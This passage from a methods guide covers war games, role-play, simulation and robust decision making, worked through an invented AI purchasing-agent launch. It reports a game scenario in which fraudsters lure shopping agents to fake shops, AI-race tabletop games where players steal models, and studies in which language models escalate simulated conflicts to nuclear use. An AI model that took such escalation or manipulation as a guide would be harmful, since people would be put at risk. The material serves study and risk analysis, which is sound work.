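4. Turn length: match it to the speed of the actors. Fraudsters adapt within hours and regulators within months, so if every turn covered six months, the regulator could answer a fraud as soon as it happened.
5. Adjudication: decide who rules on what each move brings about, and how.
6. Red team: choose people who don't report to the plan's owner, allow them any move that a real adversary could make, and give nobody on the company's side the power to cancel one.
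7. Recording: log every move and every ruling, with the reasons for both.
8. Debriefing: keep at least an hour at the end to ask what each team believed, what it feared and what it nearly did.

Adjudication probably affects the result more than any other step. In Kriegsspiel, the Prussian war game of the 1820s, umpires settled battles with tables and dice. By the 1870s many umpires relied on their own judgement because the rules were too slow. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) describes the methods that current handbooks recognise. In rigid adjudication the rules determine the result, in free adjudication the umpire decides using professional judgement, and in semi-rigid adjudication the rules produce a result that the umpire may change.

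Rules limit an umpire's bias but work poorly for moves that nobody foresaw, which are the moves a team searching for failures wants to find. Under free adjudication, an umpire who likes the plan can save it from failing without noticing. Epstein cites the war-gaming specialist Stephen Downes-Martin, who argues that the umpire is the dominant player in a game rather than a neutral controller. Analysts should therefore study the umpires' behaviour as closely as the players'.

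### Two turns of the purchasing-agent game

In the company's game (all its details are invented), twelve players form five teams, with three umpires and two note-takers.

| Team | Players | Aim | What it alone knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform (the company) | 3 | Keep households using the agents | How often the agents misread pages |
| Retailers: two rival chains and a group of small shops | 3, each playing separately | Profit, or survival for the small shops | Their own stock and costs |
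| Regulator | 2 | Prevent harm without blocking a useful product | Complaints, which arrive two weeks late |
| Consumer group | 2 | Protect households with and without agents | Its members' reports |
| Fraudsters | 2 | Steal as much as possible | Which tricks work on an agent of their own |

The red team plays the fraudsters. Its members come from an outside security firm, and the company pays them a bonus if they push the game past a threshold.

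The four turns last 75 minutes each and cover launch week, the rest of the first six months, the next six months, and the second year. In each turn, the teams talk to whomever they like and then hand in written moves without seeing the others'. When the effect of a move is in doubt, each umpire writes down the probability that it occurs, and they all reveal their numbers together. The effect occurs if the roll of a 100-sided die is no higher than the median estimate. The procedure is adapted from one that Epstein takes from the game designer Tom Mouat, who also recommends recording how far apart the estimates were.

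In launch week, the teams make these moves:

- The platform releases all the agents at once. To prevent hoarding, it limits each order to two weeks' supply of baby formula.
- One retail chain cuts its formula price by 20% for the week to attract the agents.
- The regulator asks the company for monthly reports.
- The consumer group starts comparing what members pay with and without an agent.
- The fraudsters open 200 shops on a marketplace. They sell detergent and nappies honestly, at a loss of 0.50 an order, to earn good ratings.

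The umpires put the chance that the agents stock up on cheap formula at 30%, 50% and 60%. The die shows 41, so the agents stock up. The chain's player points out that an agent places three orders a week, so it can buy six weeks' supply without breaking the limit. If 80,000 households use one tin a week each, their agents buy 480,000 tins. The chain has 450,000 and sells out by Saturday. Meanwhile, the fake shops fill 100,000 orders, which costs the fraudsters 50,000.

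The second turn runs to the end of August:

- The platform changes its limit to cover everything a household buys in a fortnight.
- Both chains start requiring a person to confirm any agent's order for formula.
- The regulator, working from old complaints, asks the company to explain the empty shelves.
- The consumer group advises all parents to keep a month's supply at home.
- The fraudsters list formula in all 200 shops, with no confirmation needed.

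The umpires put the chance that the consumer group's advice empties a region's shelves for three days at 25%, 40% and 55%. The die shows 58, so the shelves recover after two days. But many households don't answer the confirmation requests in time, so their agents look elsewhere and find 200 well-rated shops with formula in stock. The umpires put the chance that the agents will buy there at 30%, 70% and 80%. The die shows 22, so the agents buy. The fraudsters running the shops take 60,000 orders at 40 each, deliver nothing and disappear with 2.4 million.

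Every team except the fraudsters was trying to protect somebody, but the chains' safeguard sent the agents to the fake shops, and the consumer group's advice made the shortage worse. On a futures wheel, shortages and fake shops would probably have ended up on separate branches, but in the game the fraudsters connected them because they were looking for an opportunity.

The company can now check each link outside the game. It can test whether its agents will place three formula orders in a week, build fake shops to see whether the agents buy from them, and ask real chains whether they would demand confirmation. It could also have the real agents place the orders in the next game, so that the umpires don't have to guess what the agents would do.

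### How little one play proves

An outcome that arises in 10% of plays has only a 10% chance of appearing in a single game, and a 27% chance of appearing at least once in three. The number of plays n that gives a 90% chance of seeing it satisfies

1 − 0.9ⁿ ≥ 0.9, so n ≥ ln 0.1 / ln 0.9 ≈ 21.9

which means 22 plays. With 17 people in the room, that comes to 374 person-days. The calculation also assumes that the plays are independent, and the same umpires with the same opinions would make them less so.

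Seeing an outcome in one play of a game doesn't show how often it would occur. The fraud that succeeded might succeed in 10% of plays or in 90%. Where a die roll decided what happened, the company should report the umpires' probability estimate instead of the result of the roll. For example, "The shortage lasted only two days" would be a misleading summary if the umpires' median estimate was a 40% chance of it lasting three.

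Playing a game once can still be very useful for discovering a mechanism. The loophole in the formula limit exists even if players rarely find it, and the company can confirm it in an afternoon. It can't confirm a claim such as "the regulator will respond slowly" that way, because the claim is based on how two people behaved on one day.

### Four famous games

Between the world wars, officers at the US Naval War College played well over a hundred strategic games, nearly all of them against Japan. In early games the fleet often rushed across the Pacific and arrived damaged, far from any dock that could repair it. The games helped move the Navy towards a slower plan, capturing island bases along the way, and it broadly followed that plan in the war. Admiral Chester Nimitz later said that nothing in the war had surprised the Navy except the kamikaze tactics.

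Nimitz overstated how much the games had anticipated. Japanese skill at night fighting, and a torpedo with a far longer range than American officers thought possible, caused the Navy heavy losses around Guadalcanal in 1942. Playing more games would not have revealed the torpedo's range, because the designers didn't know it and could not put it in the rules. The college's real advantage was that it ran games repeatedly over two decades, with players who went on to command the fleet.

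The Pentagon's SIGMA war games of the 1960s dealt with Vietnam. In 1964, they explored what would happen if the United States put growing military pressure on North Vietnam, including bombing. The players representing the North sent more men and supplies south instead of giving in, and the American side came under pressure to commit ground troops. McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, and General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, took part in the September game. The United States still began sustained bombing the following March, and the war went much as the game had. A supporter of bombing could have argued that the umpires had assumed it would fail, and the game itself couldn't have settled that argument.

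Millennium Challenge 2002 was much bigger. It had some 13,500 participants and cost about $250 million. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the red team, which represented a hostile state in the Persian Gulf. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that the Americans could not intercept them, then struck first with missiles and swarms of small boats, sinking 16 American ships in the simulation.

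The organisers refloated the fleet and started again. This was defensible, since thousands of troops were waiting to take part in live exercises and a second attempt might have exposed other weaknesses. But they then restricted what the red team could do, for example by ordering it to reveal some of its air defences. Van Riper gave up his command in protest. The military command in charge later acknowledged in its report that these constraints had scripted the outcome. By the end, the exercise was a rehearsal rather than a test, and Van Riper objected to anyone treating the new methods of fighting as proven.

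Crimson Contagion, an exercise the US Department of Health and Human Services ran in 2019, simulated an influenza pandemic that began in China and killed 586,000 Americans. Participants from federal agencies and 12 states couldn't agree on who was in charge, and found that the country lacked the money and the capacity to produce enough masks and other supplies. A draft report described these problems in October. Within six months COVID-19 had exposed nearly all of them, and states were bidding against each other for equipment. The exercise was less useful for anticipating the faulty test kits that delayed the real response in early 2020, because laboratories already knew how to detect influenza.

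A few months was too little time to rebuild a national stockpile, so one exercise couldn't fairly be expected to have prevented the shortages. But somebody could have settled who was in charge in that time. If the purchasing-agent company held a game in the last week of February, it would be too late to change much except the launch date.

Famous games are also a biased sample. People remember the ones that resembled later events, and nobody has counted the games whose warnings did not come true. A fair measure of accuracy needs many forecasts, including the wrong ones.

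### Green's experiments

The best data of that kind come from experiments on role-playing, the part of a war game where people act out a confrontation. Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, disguised six real disputes and compared three ways of predicting the decisions made in them. Students acting out the parties' roles were right 64% of the time. Game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically, were right 37% of the time, and students using only their own judgement were right 28% of the time.

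Critics suggested that some types of conflict might suit game theorists better than others. In reply, *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) added three disputes of types that game theorists had chosen for their own research. Green combined these with five of the original six conflicts, leaving out the one in which the parties did not interact. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts.

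| Conflict | Picking at random | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists and a government over funding | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players and team owners over revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| An appliance maker and supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| A telephone company takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Managers over a large investment | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
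| An employee over her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria over river water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses and management over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The game theorists did do better on the three new disputes, averaging 39%, but role-play averaged 63% on them. Role-play was more accurate than the game theorists in all eight conflicts, which would happen by chance once in 256 times (2⁸) if the two methods were equally good. Combining the role-players' forecasts for each conflict gave the right answer in seven of the eight, which is another reason to run several plays.

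People expected a different result. When Green asked 77 academics, students and practitioners beforehand how accurate the forecasts would be, their median guesses were 50% for game theorists and 40% for role-play.

The game theorists were unpaid, but lack of effort doesn't seem to explain their results. Those who spent 40 minutes or more on a forecast did no better than those who spent less, and the experienced ones did no better than the newcomers. Armstrong thinks the 2002 study's design, if anything, favoured game theory, but he isn't a neutral judge, since three of the conflicts it used came from his own earlier research on role-playing.

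A bigger worry is how much these experiments differ from the purchasing-agent case. Each forecaster chose from a short list of possible decisions, so they didn't have to do the hard work of thinking of the right one themselves. Most of the disputes had two main parties and ended in a single decision. The company has to anticipate the moves of thousands of retailers over two years, and nobody can give it a list of the possibilities. The experiments also covered only eight conflicts, however many forecasts each one attracted.

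The results suggest adding a short exercise to the one-day game. If the company mostly wants to know whether a large chain would block its agents, it could have ten small groups act out that one negotiation in an afternoon. This would be closer to what Green tested than a full war game is.

The company would then have to believe the result. When New Zealand split what remained of its monopoly electricity generator into three in 1999, executives at a private competitor, Contact Energy, role-played the managers of the generating companies in the new market. They ignored the behaviour that emerged because it was so far from what they thought sensible. Green reports that a manager later said the exercise had predicted the future, "as we were to find out to our cost".

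### Intelligence Rising

Researchers have held war games about AI for several years. The best documented is probably Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise about a race to build very powerful AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw lessons from 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play in all.

Four teams represent two governments and two technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses two policy actions of any kind and decides how to divide its research effort, without knowing what the others have chosen. It can keep either choice secret. Research follows two paths, one for language and one for AI that learns by acting. Both lead towards systems that would change society as much as the industrial revolution did. New applications bring "concerns", harmful side effects that the players may or may not deal with. Each team also has a budget and separate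 scores for soft, hard and cyber power. A facilitator rules on the policy actions, sometimes with dice.

Players in these games very often stole AI models or research secrets, and the victims tended to neglect their security and discover the theft late in the game. Teams losing the race sometimes attacked before the leader could deploy its system. In about a third of the most recent games, competition for computing power was the leading factor in China's actions towards Taiwan. Games went better when rival states coordinated, or when players paused development to check that their systems were safe.

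Some of these patterns come partly from the rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early, and they report that companies outpace governments in most games. The games are therefore weak evidence that this would happen in the real world, though it may well. The thefts were more the players' own idea, although giving every team a score for cyber power encourages players to use it.

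The assessment has other limits, most of which Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge. The three facilitators helped design the game, ruled on the players' moves and wrote up the lessons. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the evidence comes from memory. A fourth researcher, who had not facilitated, asked each of them to list lessons separately before they compared notes. This helps a little, but the facilitators had already been exchanging experiences for years.

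The players were mostly people interested in AI risk, and most in-person games took place in Britain or the United States. The facilitators noticed that players were more comfortable in Western roles, and that even Americans struggled to switch between playing a Democratic and a Republican president. So the fact that players in China's role took AI safety seriously is better evidence of the players' own views than of how China would act.

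To unsettle the players, the game's designers made AI progress faster than they expected it to be, and the real pace turned out closer to the game's than to their own estimates. But they did not publish dated predictions for others to score. The purchasing-agent company could publish such predictions after its own game, and could bring in an umpire who had no part in the design.

### Language models as players

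Language models could play all 22 games before the company could arrange the first one with human players. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) makes a good case for using them this way. Human players bring different backgrounds and moods, and it is impractical to run enough games to average out these differences. With AI players, researchers can specify the background, change one condition at a time, record everything and run hundreds of games in hours. League and Dawson add that AI players should be compared with human players, who also have many faults.

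They also warn that every copy of a model has the same biases, so a thousand runs measure that model's habits precisely but don't show whether anyone else shares them. If a model playing the fraudsters never tries to exploit a shortage, the company will see no such fraud in a thousand games and may conclude that the risk is close to zero.

Such results are hard to interpret, as the argument over nuclear escalation shows. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Schneider and colleagues (2024) found that all five models they tested escalated conflicts, in rare cases to nuclear weapons. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) simulated nuclear crises between newer models, and according to League and Dawson, 95% of the simulations involved tactical nuclear weapons.

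League and Dawson then ran their own game about two nuclear powers with a border dispute. The AI players avoided war when they had no set objectives, even after one side received extra nuclear weapons. But when League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson suspect that this objective caused the escalation. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, instead attribute escalation to training data full of writing about coercion and deterrence.

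Three set-ups with a few runs each are too few to settle the question, as League and Dawson admit. Their players also described moves freely, while the earlier players chose from a menu, and that difference could matter as much as the objective. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs of one model in one scenario, with and without objectives, and with and without a menu. The company should vary its own game in the same way before it concludes that AI retailers are ruthless, since the instruction to "maximise profit" may be enough to make them act that way.

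AI players may also repeat history instead of responding to the game. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened earlier in the game. A simulated retailer might copy what shops did when price-comparison websites arrived, even though purchasing agents give it different options.

Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, objects that even a model that mirrored human decision-making would not capture how weird people are. This objection is strong when the game is meant to predict people, but weaker when AI systems will make the real decisions. Payne gives a related reason for running such games: armed forces already use AI for intelligence analysis and decision support, so it matters how these systems reason about strategy. In the purchasing-agent game, the agents can play themselves, but humans need to play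 the parents who ignore confirmation requests.

Matlin and Riedl (2026) take a stricter position in their paper *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*. They argue that no war game using language models should inform planning, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case, meaning a documented argument, open to inspection, that relying on the game is safe. For now, they think such games should be used only to stress-test AI agents that influence decisions. The dangers they name include "decision laundering", opaque adjudication and a failure of strategic imagination. For the company, decision laundering might mean citing a thousand AI games to support a launch date it had already chosen.

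The demand seems right for any claim about how likely an outcome is, but too strict for collecting ideas. If an AI fraudster suggests a trick and the company then tries it on the real agents, the trial provides the evidence, regardless of whether a person or a model thought of the trick.

### Language models as umpires

The position paper warns of a particular danger when language models both play and adjudicate, because their output then determines both what the actors attempt and what happens as a result. An AI umpire needs checking even when the players are human. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, reports that a few of the college's seminars have already used language models to speed up adjudication.

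Epstein measured how consistent AI umpires are by having them rule again on 378 moves from nine games of an exercise about an AI security incident, using the same dice rolls. In one case, a player claimed a 60% chance of success and the die showed 10. Under the rulebook, the player needed 9 and had a bonus of 2, so the move succeeded. Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruling freely, required a 12 and gave no bonus, so the move failed.

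The umpires were also inconsistent. When they ruled freely on the same moves a second time, Claude Opus 5 changed 16% of the outcomes and Gemini changed 14%. When they started from the rulebook's number and could only adjust it, they changed 3% and 6% respectively. A gap in this direction is expected, but its size makes the choice of method important. Under free adjudication, switching models changed only about three percentage points more outcomes than rerunning the same model, and with nine games even that difference is uncertain.

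A panel of four models reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes. Most of the reversals cancelled out, so the total number of successes rose by only eight, and the success rate alone would have shown almost no change. The spread of the panel's estimates did not indicate which rulings were fragile, so Mouat's advice to record that spread may be less useful with AI umpires than with people.

None of this shows which rulings were correct. The players' moves were also scripted, so nobody could react to a changed outcome. In a live game, one reversed ruling can alter everything that follows. If the agents had not bought from the fake shops in launch week, the fraudsters would have had no good ratings to exploit when the shelves emptied. A company that uses an AI umpire should give it a rule to start from, repeat its rulings on the decisive moves, and state how many rulings each conclusion depends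 on. Epstein found that one of the exercise's published conclusions depended on only 15 rulings.

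## Choosing among the methods and combining them

Most teams cannot use all four methods fully before a release, so they have to choose the method that suits the consequence that worries them. The times in the table are rough estimates for four people who already have the data they need for the purchasing-agent case.

| | Cross-impact analysis | System dynamics | Agent-based simulation | War game |
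|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Events, probabilities, a judgement for each pair | Stocks, flows, delays | Each actor's rules or language model, and who deals with whom | Roles, aims, private information, adjudication |
| New effects or known ones | Weighs known events, shows indirect links | Weighs known loops, can give surprising timing | Can show new effects of known rules | Players find new moves but cannot weigh them |
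| Feedback | Weak unless events have dates | Main strength | Strong | Only over a few turns |
| Differences between actors | Only as separate events | Averaged within groups | Main strength | A few roles, in depth |
| Deliberate adversaries | Only as a listed event | Only as a fixed response | Only if actors can change their strategy | Main strength |
| Output | Probabilities or consistent scenarios | Curves over time | Many possible histories | A few sequences of moves, with reasons |
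| Time | One to two weeks | Two to six weeks | Two to six months | A day to play, a month to prepare |
| Scored record | Almost none | Good for some epidemic forecasts, disputed for World3 | Matches standard economic forecasts in ordinary times | Good for role-play of single decisions, almost none for full games |

An agent-based simulation can produce results its builders didn't expect. For example, it could show that two harmless pricing rules together produce a daily swing in demand. But it can miss even an obvious fraud, such as the fake shops in the war game, unless somebody programs it in. Using language models as the agents partly addresses this problem because they can make moves that nobody programmed, although copies of one model will probably overlook the same moves.

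Role-play has perhaps the most encouraging record, but Green's experiments say little about an umpire's view of retail prices two years from now.

The methods also differ in whose time they take. Cross-impact analysis and war games need time from busy specialists, who have to come back whenever the launch plan changes. A model takes longer to build, but the team can change it and rerun it overnight.

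### When individuals matter

System dynamics and agent-based simulation both handle feedback, so choosing between them is harder. *Heterogeneity and Network Structure in the Dynamics of Diffusion* (Rahmandad and Sterman, 2008) compared them on the same invented disease. The aggregate model sorted 200 people into the same four groups as the COVID-19 model SEIRb and assumed that everyone mixed evenly. The individual-level model tracked each person and let the disease pass only between contacts. Rahmandad and Sterman tried five contact networks, from one that linked everybody to a ring where people met only their nearest neighbours. They tested each network both with the same contact rate for everyone and with rates that varied between people. They ran each of the ten combinations 1,000 times, with the same average rates as the aggregate model.

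The two models agreed well on when the epidemic would peak. The aggregate model's date fell within the range that covered 95% of the individual-level runs in all ten combinations. Its estimate of the number of people ill at the peak fell within the corresponding range in six combinations, and its estimate of the total who would catch the disease in only three. It put that total at 98% of the population, while the individual-level model's averages ranged from 51% to 97%. In 2–7% of the individual-level runs, the disease died out early by chance, which can't happen in the aggregate model.

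Some of this agreement arises because the individual-level runs varied so widely. With a few very well-connected people and varied contact rates, 95% of the peaks came between day 4 and day 75, so the aggregate model's forecast of day 48 was very likely to fall within that range. Rahmandad and Sterman reply that health officials have to prepare for the whole range anyway, and care little whether the average is day 44 or day 48.

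The aggregate model could fit past data well and still be wrong. When the researchers treated individual-level runs as real epidemics and fitted the aggregate model to them, it matched the case counts almost perfectly. But on the ring, with identical contact rates, it typically estimated that each case would infect 1.6 others in a fully susceptible population, when the true figure was 4.1. The estimate was too low because it included the network's effect on the spread. If the company fitted an aggregate model to the spread of wrong product records in its trial, it could make the same mistake and misjudge the effect of changing which agents share records.

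The choice of model can also change a decision. In the network with a few very well-connected people, a policy of reducing contacts as cases rose prevented infection in 75% of the population if everyone had the same contact rate, but in 59% if the rates varied. If the policy's cost per person is two-thirds of the value of avoiding one case, its benefits exceed its cost only in the model with equal contact rates.

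However, the same policy cut the total share of people infected in the aggregate model from 98% to 19%, a bigger change than any from switching models. People staying home out of fear, without being told to, could have a similar effect. Leaving a reaction out of a model can therefore distort its results more than leaving out the differences between individuals.

For the purchasing agents, this suggests starting with an aggregate model that includes the main reactions, and modelling individuals when the company needs to know how far something will spread, whether it might die out by chance, or whether to target particular actors. The review backlog therefore suits an aggregate model, while wrong records need an individual-level one. This is only a starting rule, because the experiment covered one simple disease in a small population with fixed networks. Modellers can also split an aggregate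 model into more groups, which Rahmandad and Sterman deliberately didn't do, to make the contrast as sharp as possible.

### Looking for choices that hold up

Either kind of model needs numbers that nobody knows before a release. In *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, Bankes (1992) argues that many policy models go wrong because people build them as if they could predict, when no experiment can check the predictions. He tells a story about military planners who keep adding detail to a combat simulation to make it credible, until it is too large for them to test its assumptions properly. They then abandon it and start work on its successor.

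Bankes proposed exploratory modelling, which *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993) defines as using computational experiments to help people reason about very uncertain systems. Analysts run a model, or several simple ones, under many different assumptions. Each run shows only what would follow if its assumptions were true. Analysts use the results to argue for a choice, and people should be able to inspect that argument without having to trust the computer.

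Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, developed this into robust decision making. They designed it for "deep uncertainty", where people don't know or can't agree on how a system works, how likely the possibilities are, or how to value the outcomes. It works roughly like this:

1. List the actions available, the uncertainties outside anyone's control, the measures of success, and the relationships that connect them.
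2. Have a computer generate hundreds to millions of possible futures.
3. Pick a promising strategy and search for the futures where it does worst compared with the alternatives.
4. Change the strategy to deal with those futures, often by letting it adapt to new information, and search again.

Analysts often judge a strategy by its regret, which is the gap between its result in a given future and the best result any option would have achieved in that future. Suppose one design of the purchasing agents would save households 4% if retailers compete but cost them 6% if they don't. A second, more cautious design would save them 3% if retailers compete and cost them 1% if they don't. The first design has a regret of 0 percentage points with competition and 5 without it, while the second has a regret of 1 and 0. The first design is better on average only if the chance of competition is above 83%.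 The company may have no idea what that chance is, but it can probably tell whether it is confident that the chance exceeds 83%.

In a recent application, the Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) tested plans for the Colorado River's two main reservoirs in 400 possible futures, using methods the agency had first adopted with RAND for a 2012 study. The agency partly blamed earlier probability-based forecasts for too little protection against drought. This time, it assigned no probabilities to the futures because scientists don't agree on how to estimate them.

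The table shows the share of futures in which each lake stays above a warning level throughout 2027–2039. An acre-foot is about 1.2 million litres.

| Plan | Largest planned cut in a year's deliveries (million acre-feet) | Lake Powell stays above 3,500 feet | Lake Mead stays above 975 feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Action | 0.6 | 4% | 32% |
| Basic Coordination | 1.48 | 19% | 62% |
| Supply Driven, with cuts in proportion to use | 2.1 | 35% | 81% |
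| Preferred, as modelled | 3.6 | 58% | 72% |
| Enhanced Coordination | 3.0 | 81% | 74% |
| Maximum Operational Flexibility | 4.0 | 94% | 77% |

The analysis also showed what would make each plan fail. Under the preferred plan, Lake Powell would probably drop below 3,500 feet within the first ten years if the river's flow averaged 10.1 million acre-feet a year or less. The driest decade on record averaged 11.8 million, although the decade ending in 2026 will probably average about 11.5 million. People can debate whether an average as low as 10.1 million is likely without agreeing on a forecast.

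The 58% is not a probability. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) explains that analysts took 200 of the futures from three existing sets and the other 200 from two more, which they added mostly to fill gaps, after removing 996 very wet futures from one of those two. A different selection would have given different percentages. For example, a plan that works in 90% of moderate futures and 30% of very dry ones scores 75% on a sample of 300 moderate and 100 very dry futures, but 60% on an even split. *Validation of exploratory modeling* (1994) therefore advises researchers to validate their research strategy, including how they choose which cases to run, instead of the model.

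The method also didn't settle who should bear the cuts. Two plans protected both lakes better than the agency's preferred plan, which it chose partly because the average cuts were smaller than in similarly protective plans. The seven states on the river never reached a long-term agreement. In August, the Interior Department (2026) set up a ten-year framework but fixed detailed guidelines only for 2027–2028. Von Kaenel (2026) reports in *Feds impose Colorado River cuts as reservoirs hit record lows* that the immediate burden fell on the Lower Basin, which could lead to a legal fight between states.

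The analysis also could not produce a plan that works in every future. In the driest futures, even the three most protective plans left Lake Mead below 975 feet in about half of the months or more. Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don’t go far enough* (2026) reported complaints that some of the draft's cuts were too shallow and that its flow estimates didn't allow for future scarcity. It will take years to find out whether the chosen plan works.

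### Taking high prices through all four methods

The purchasing-agent company worries that households will pay high prices for a year or more. It can use the four methods in sequence, with each narrowing the work for the next. All the numbers here are invented.

In the war game, the players running retail chains soon stop cutting prices because their rivals' pricing agents match every cut within minutes. A player on the company's team suggests that the purchasing agents could respond by staying for a fixed period with the first shop to cut its price, even after other shops match it. The team passes on a list of moves and the reasons for them, but not how often each move occurred.

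For the cross-impact analysis, the experts turn the moves into dated events. They put the chance of lasting high prices at 0.3 and estimate how each event would change it. They think there is a 0.5 chance that fast price matching becomes common. The chance of lasting high prices would be 0.5 if it does and 0.1 if it doesn't, so learning which happens would move the estimate by an average of 0.2. The same calculation gives 0.03 for small shops leaving the price-comparison feeds. The team takes fast matching to the next step and leaves out the small shops' departure, but it keeps any event that somebody has marked as catastrophic, whatever its score.

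**Agent-based simulation.** The team now looks for the point at which price cuts stop paying. A full simulation would include shops of different sizes, but ten identical ones are enough to show the idea. Each sells 1,000 bottles of detergent a day at 10.00, and each bottle costs the shop 8.00, so it earns 2,000 a day. A quarter of the customers use purchasing agents, which go to the cheapest shop, and the rest don't switch. If one shop cuts its price to 9.50 and k of its nine rivals match it at once, it earns

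1.50 × (750 + 2,500/(1 + k))

a day. That is 2,063 if three rivals match and 1,875 if four do, so a cut stops paying at four. But if a bottle costs the shop 9.00, it stops paying as soon as one rival matches. The team doesn't know the retailers' costs, so it passes on the whole range, from one rival in nine (11%) to four in nine (44%).

**System dynamics.** The stock is now the share of shops with fast price matching. If 5% of the remaining shops install it each month, the share after t months is 1 − 0.95ᵗ. It reaches 11% after about two months and 44% after about eleven and a half. Suppose the competition authority takes three months to notice the high prices and another year to stop new installations. If 5% of the shops using fast matching then drop it each month, high prices last about 25 months with a threshold of 44% and almost four years with a threshold of 11%. In either case, the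 company shouldn't rely on the authority to solve the problem quickly.

The team can then test the idea from the game by assuming that every rival matches the cut at once, the agents stay with the first shop for some days anyway, and the lower price lasts for 30 days in all. The cut pays if the agents stay for at least five days when a bottle costs the shop 8.00, or 14 days when it costs 9.00. Two weeks is the more robust choice because it works in both cases. But if the lower price lasts for 60 days, the agents have to stay about twice as long.

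The company should play the game again with the new rule. A retailer would probably notice that cutting its price by one cent wins two weeks of orders. The company could then require a minimum cut, but it would need to test that change in the game too.

In 1975, John Stover combined two of these methods, cross-impact analysis and system dynamics, to simulate Uruguay's economy. Gordon explains that adding a cross-impact matrix to another model brings in outside events that might change how the modelled system works. In the company's model, each run could randomly determine whether the authority opens an investigation, instead of assuming that it always does.

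### A version for two weeks

A team with ten working days can still cover each step in a simpler form:

- Days 1–2: write down the mechanism, the measure and the main reactions, using the existing list of consequences.
- Days 3–4: have five small groups role-play one decision, such as whether a chain would match a rival's price cut.
- Day 5: choose six events, put them in date order, and ask experts about each pair in one direction. That takes 15 judgements.
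- Days 6–7: put the ten-shop calculation in a spreadsheet and try three values for each of five uncertain inputs, which gives 243 combinations.
- Day 8: add the spread of fast matching and the authority's delays.
- Days 9–10: give the assumptions to somebody outside the team, who tries to reverse the conclusion, and run the spreadsheet again.

This version leaves out differences between shops and any learning by their pricing agents. It can show that a danger deserves more work, but it is poor evidence that there is no danger. If the company has time for only one step, the role-play is probably the best choice when it doesn't know how others will react, and the spreadsheet is better when it knows the reactions but not their size.

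### When agreement means little

Agreement among the four methods can be weaker evidence than it appears if they share an assumption. Suppose all four indicate that prices will stay high. If the chance of high prices starts at 50% and each method gives the right answer 80% of the time, each result in favour multiplies the odds by four. Four independent results raise the chance to 256/257, or 99.6%. If the methods all depend on the same assumption and are right or wrong together, the chance rises only to 80%.

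The sequence above is closer to the second case. The system dynamics model takes its threshold from the simulation, so it can't confirm that the threshold is right. If the same retail experts also played the game, filled in the matrix and wrote the shops' rules, their mistakes would affect every step.

Differences in inputs can look like a disagreement between methods. Rahmandad and Sterman describe an aggregate model of a smallpox attack that favoured vaccinating the whole city, and an individual-level model that favoured tracing and vaccinating people's contacts. When the aggregate model's builders used the other team's inputs, including its vaccination rates, population and size of attack, they got nearly the same results as the other team. If one team had supplied the inputs for both models, the two would probably have agreed from the start, and nobody would have learned how much the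 answer depended on those inputs.

A company can give two teams the same question and raw data, and keep them apart until each has written down its assumptions and results. The teams then swap inputs and rerun their models. If the results change with the inputs, the teams need better evidence about the inputs. If each model gives the same result as before, the teams' results differ because of how the models work.

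Separate teams aren't fully independent if they come from the same company, consult the same retailers or use the same language model to draft their assumptions. At least one team should come from outside the company and choose its own experts. A company that can't afford a second team can list its assumptions and mark which methods use each one. It should first check against real data any assumption that all four methods share, such as how quickly retailers can change their prices.

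## Using the results to decide on release and checking them afterwards

A forecast affects a release only if people have agreed in advance what to do when the forecast starts to come true. A release condition records that agreement by specifying an indicator, a threshold, an owner, a response, and how long the response takes.

The purchasing-agent company has already decided that it will not accept a region going without an essential product for three days, or small shops' sales falling by a fifth. Here are two conditions it could write (all numbers are invented).

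| | Formula shortage | Losses at small shops |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Baby formula in a region's shops, in days of normal sales, updated hourly | Small shops' online sales in regions with agents, compared with regions still waiting |
| Threshold | Less than 5.5 days | 5% lower |
| Owner | Duty manager | Head of retail relations |
| Response | Limit agents to one week's formula per household and order an emergency delivery | Stop adding regions and build a product feed that the agents can read |
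| Time needed | 12 hours for the limit, then four days for the delivery | One month for the data, then four for the feed |

Both thresholds allow for the harm that builds up while people respond. In a rush, formula sells at three times the normal rate, so 12 hours use up 1.5 days of stock. Sales then return to normal for the four days until the delivery arrives:

3 × 0.5 + 4 = 5.5

If the gap in small shops' sales widens by three percentage points a month, it grows by 15 points during the five-month response. The company therefore has to act when the gap reaches 5% to keep it below 20%.

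A condition can become useless if staff respond too slowly. If the duty manager is away from Friday evening to Monday morning, the response takes 72 hours instead of 12, and the threshold from the formula rises to 13 days. Shops normally hold ten days' stock, so the alarm would always be on. The company would need a weekend shift or a limit that switches on automatically.

A low threshold also causes false alarms. If random variation in the monthly sales comparison has a standard deviation of two percentage points, the 5% threshold has about a 14% chance of causing at least one false alarm in two years. With a standard deviation of four points, the chance is 93%, and the staff will soon stop taking the alarm seriously.

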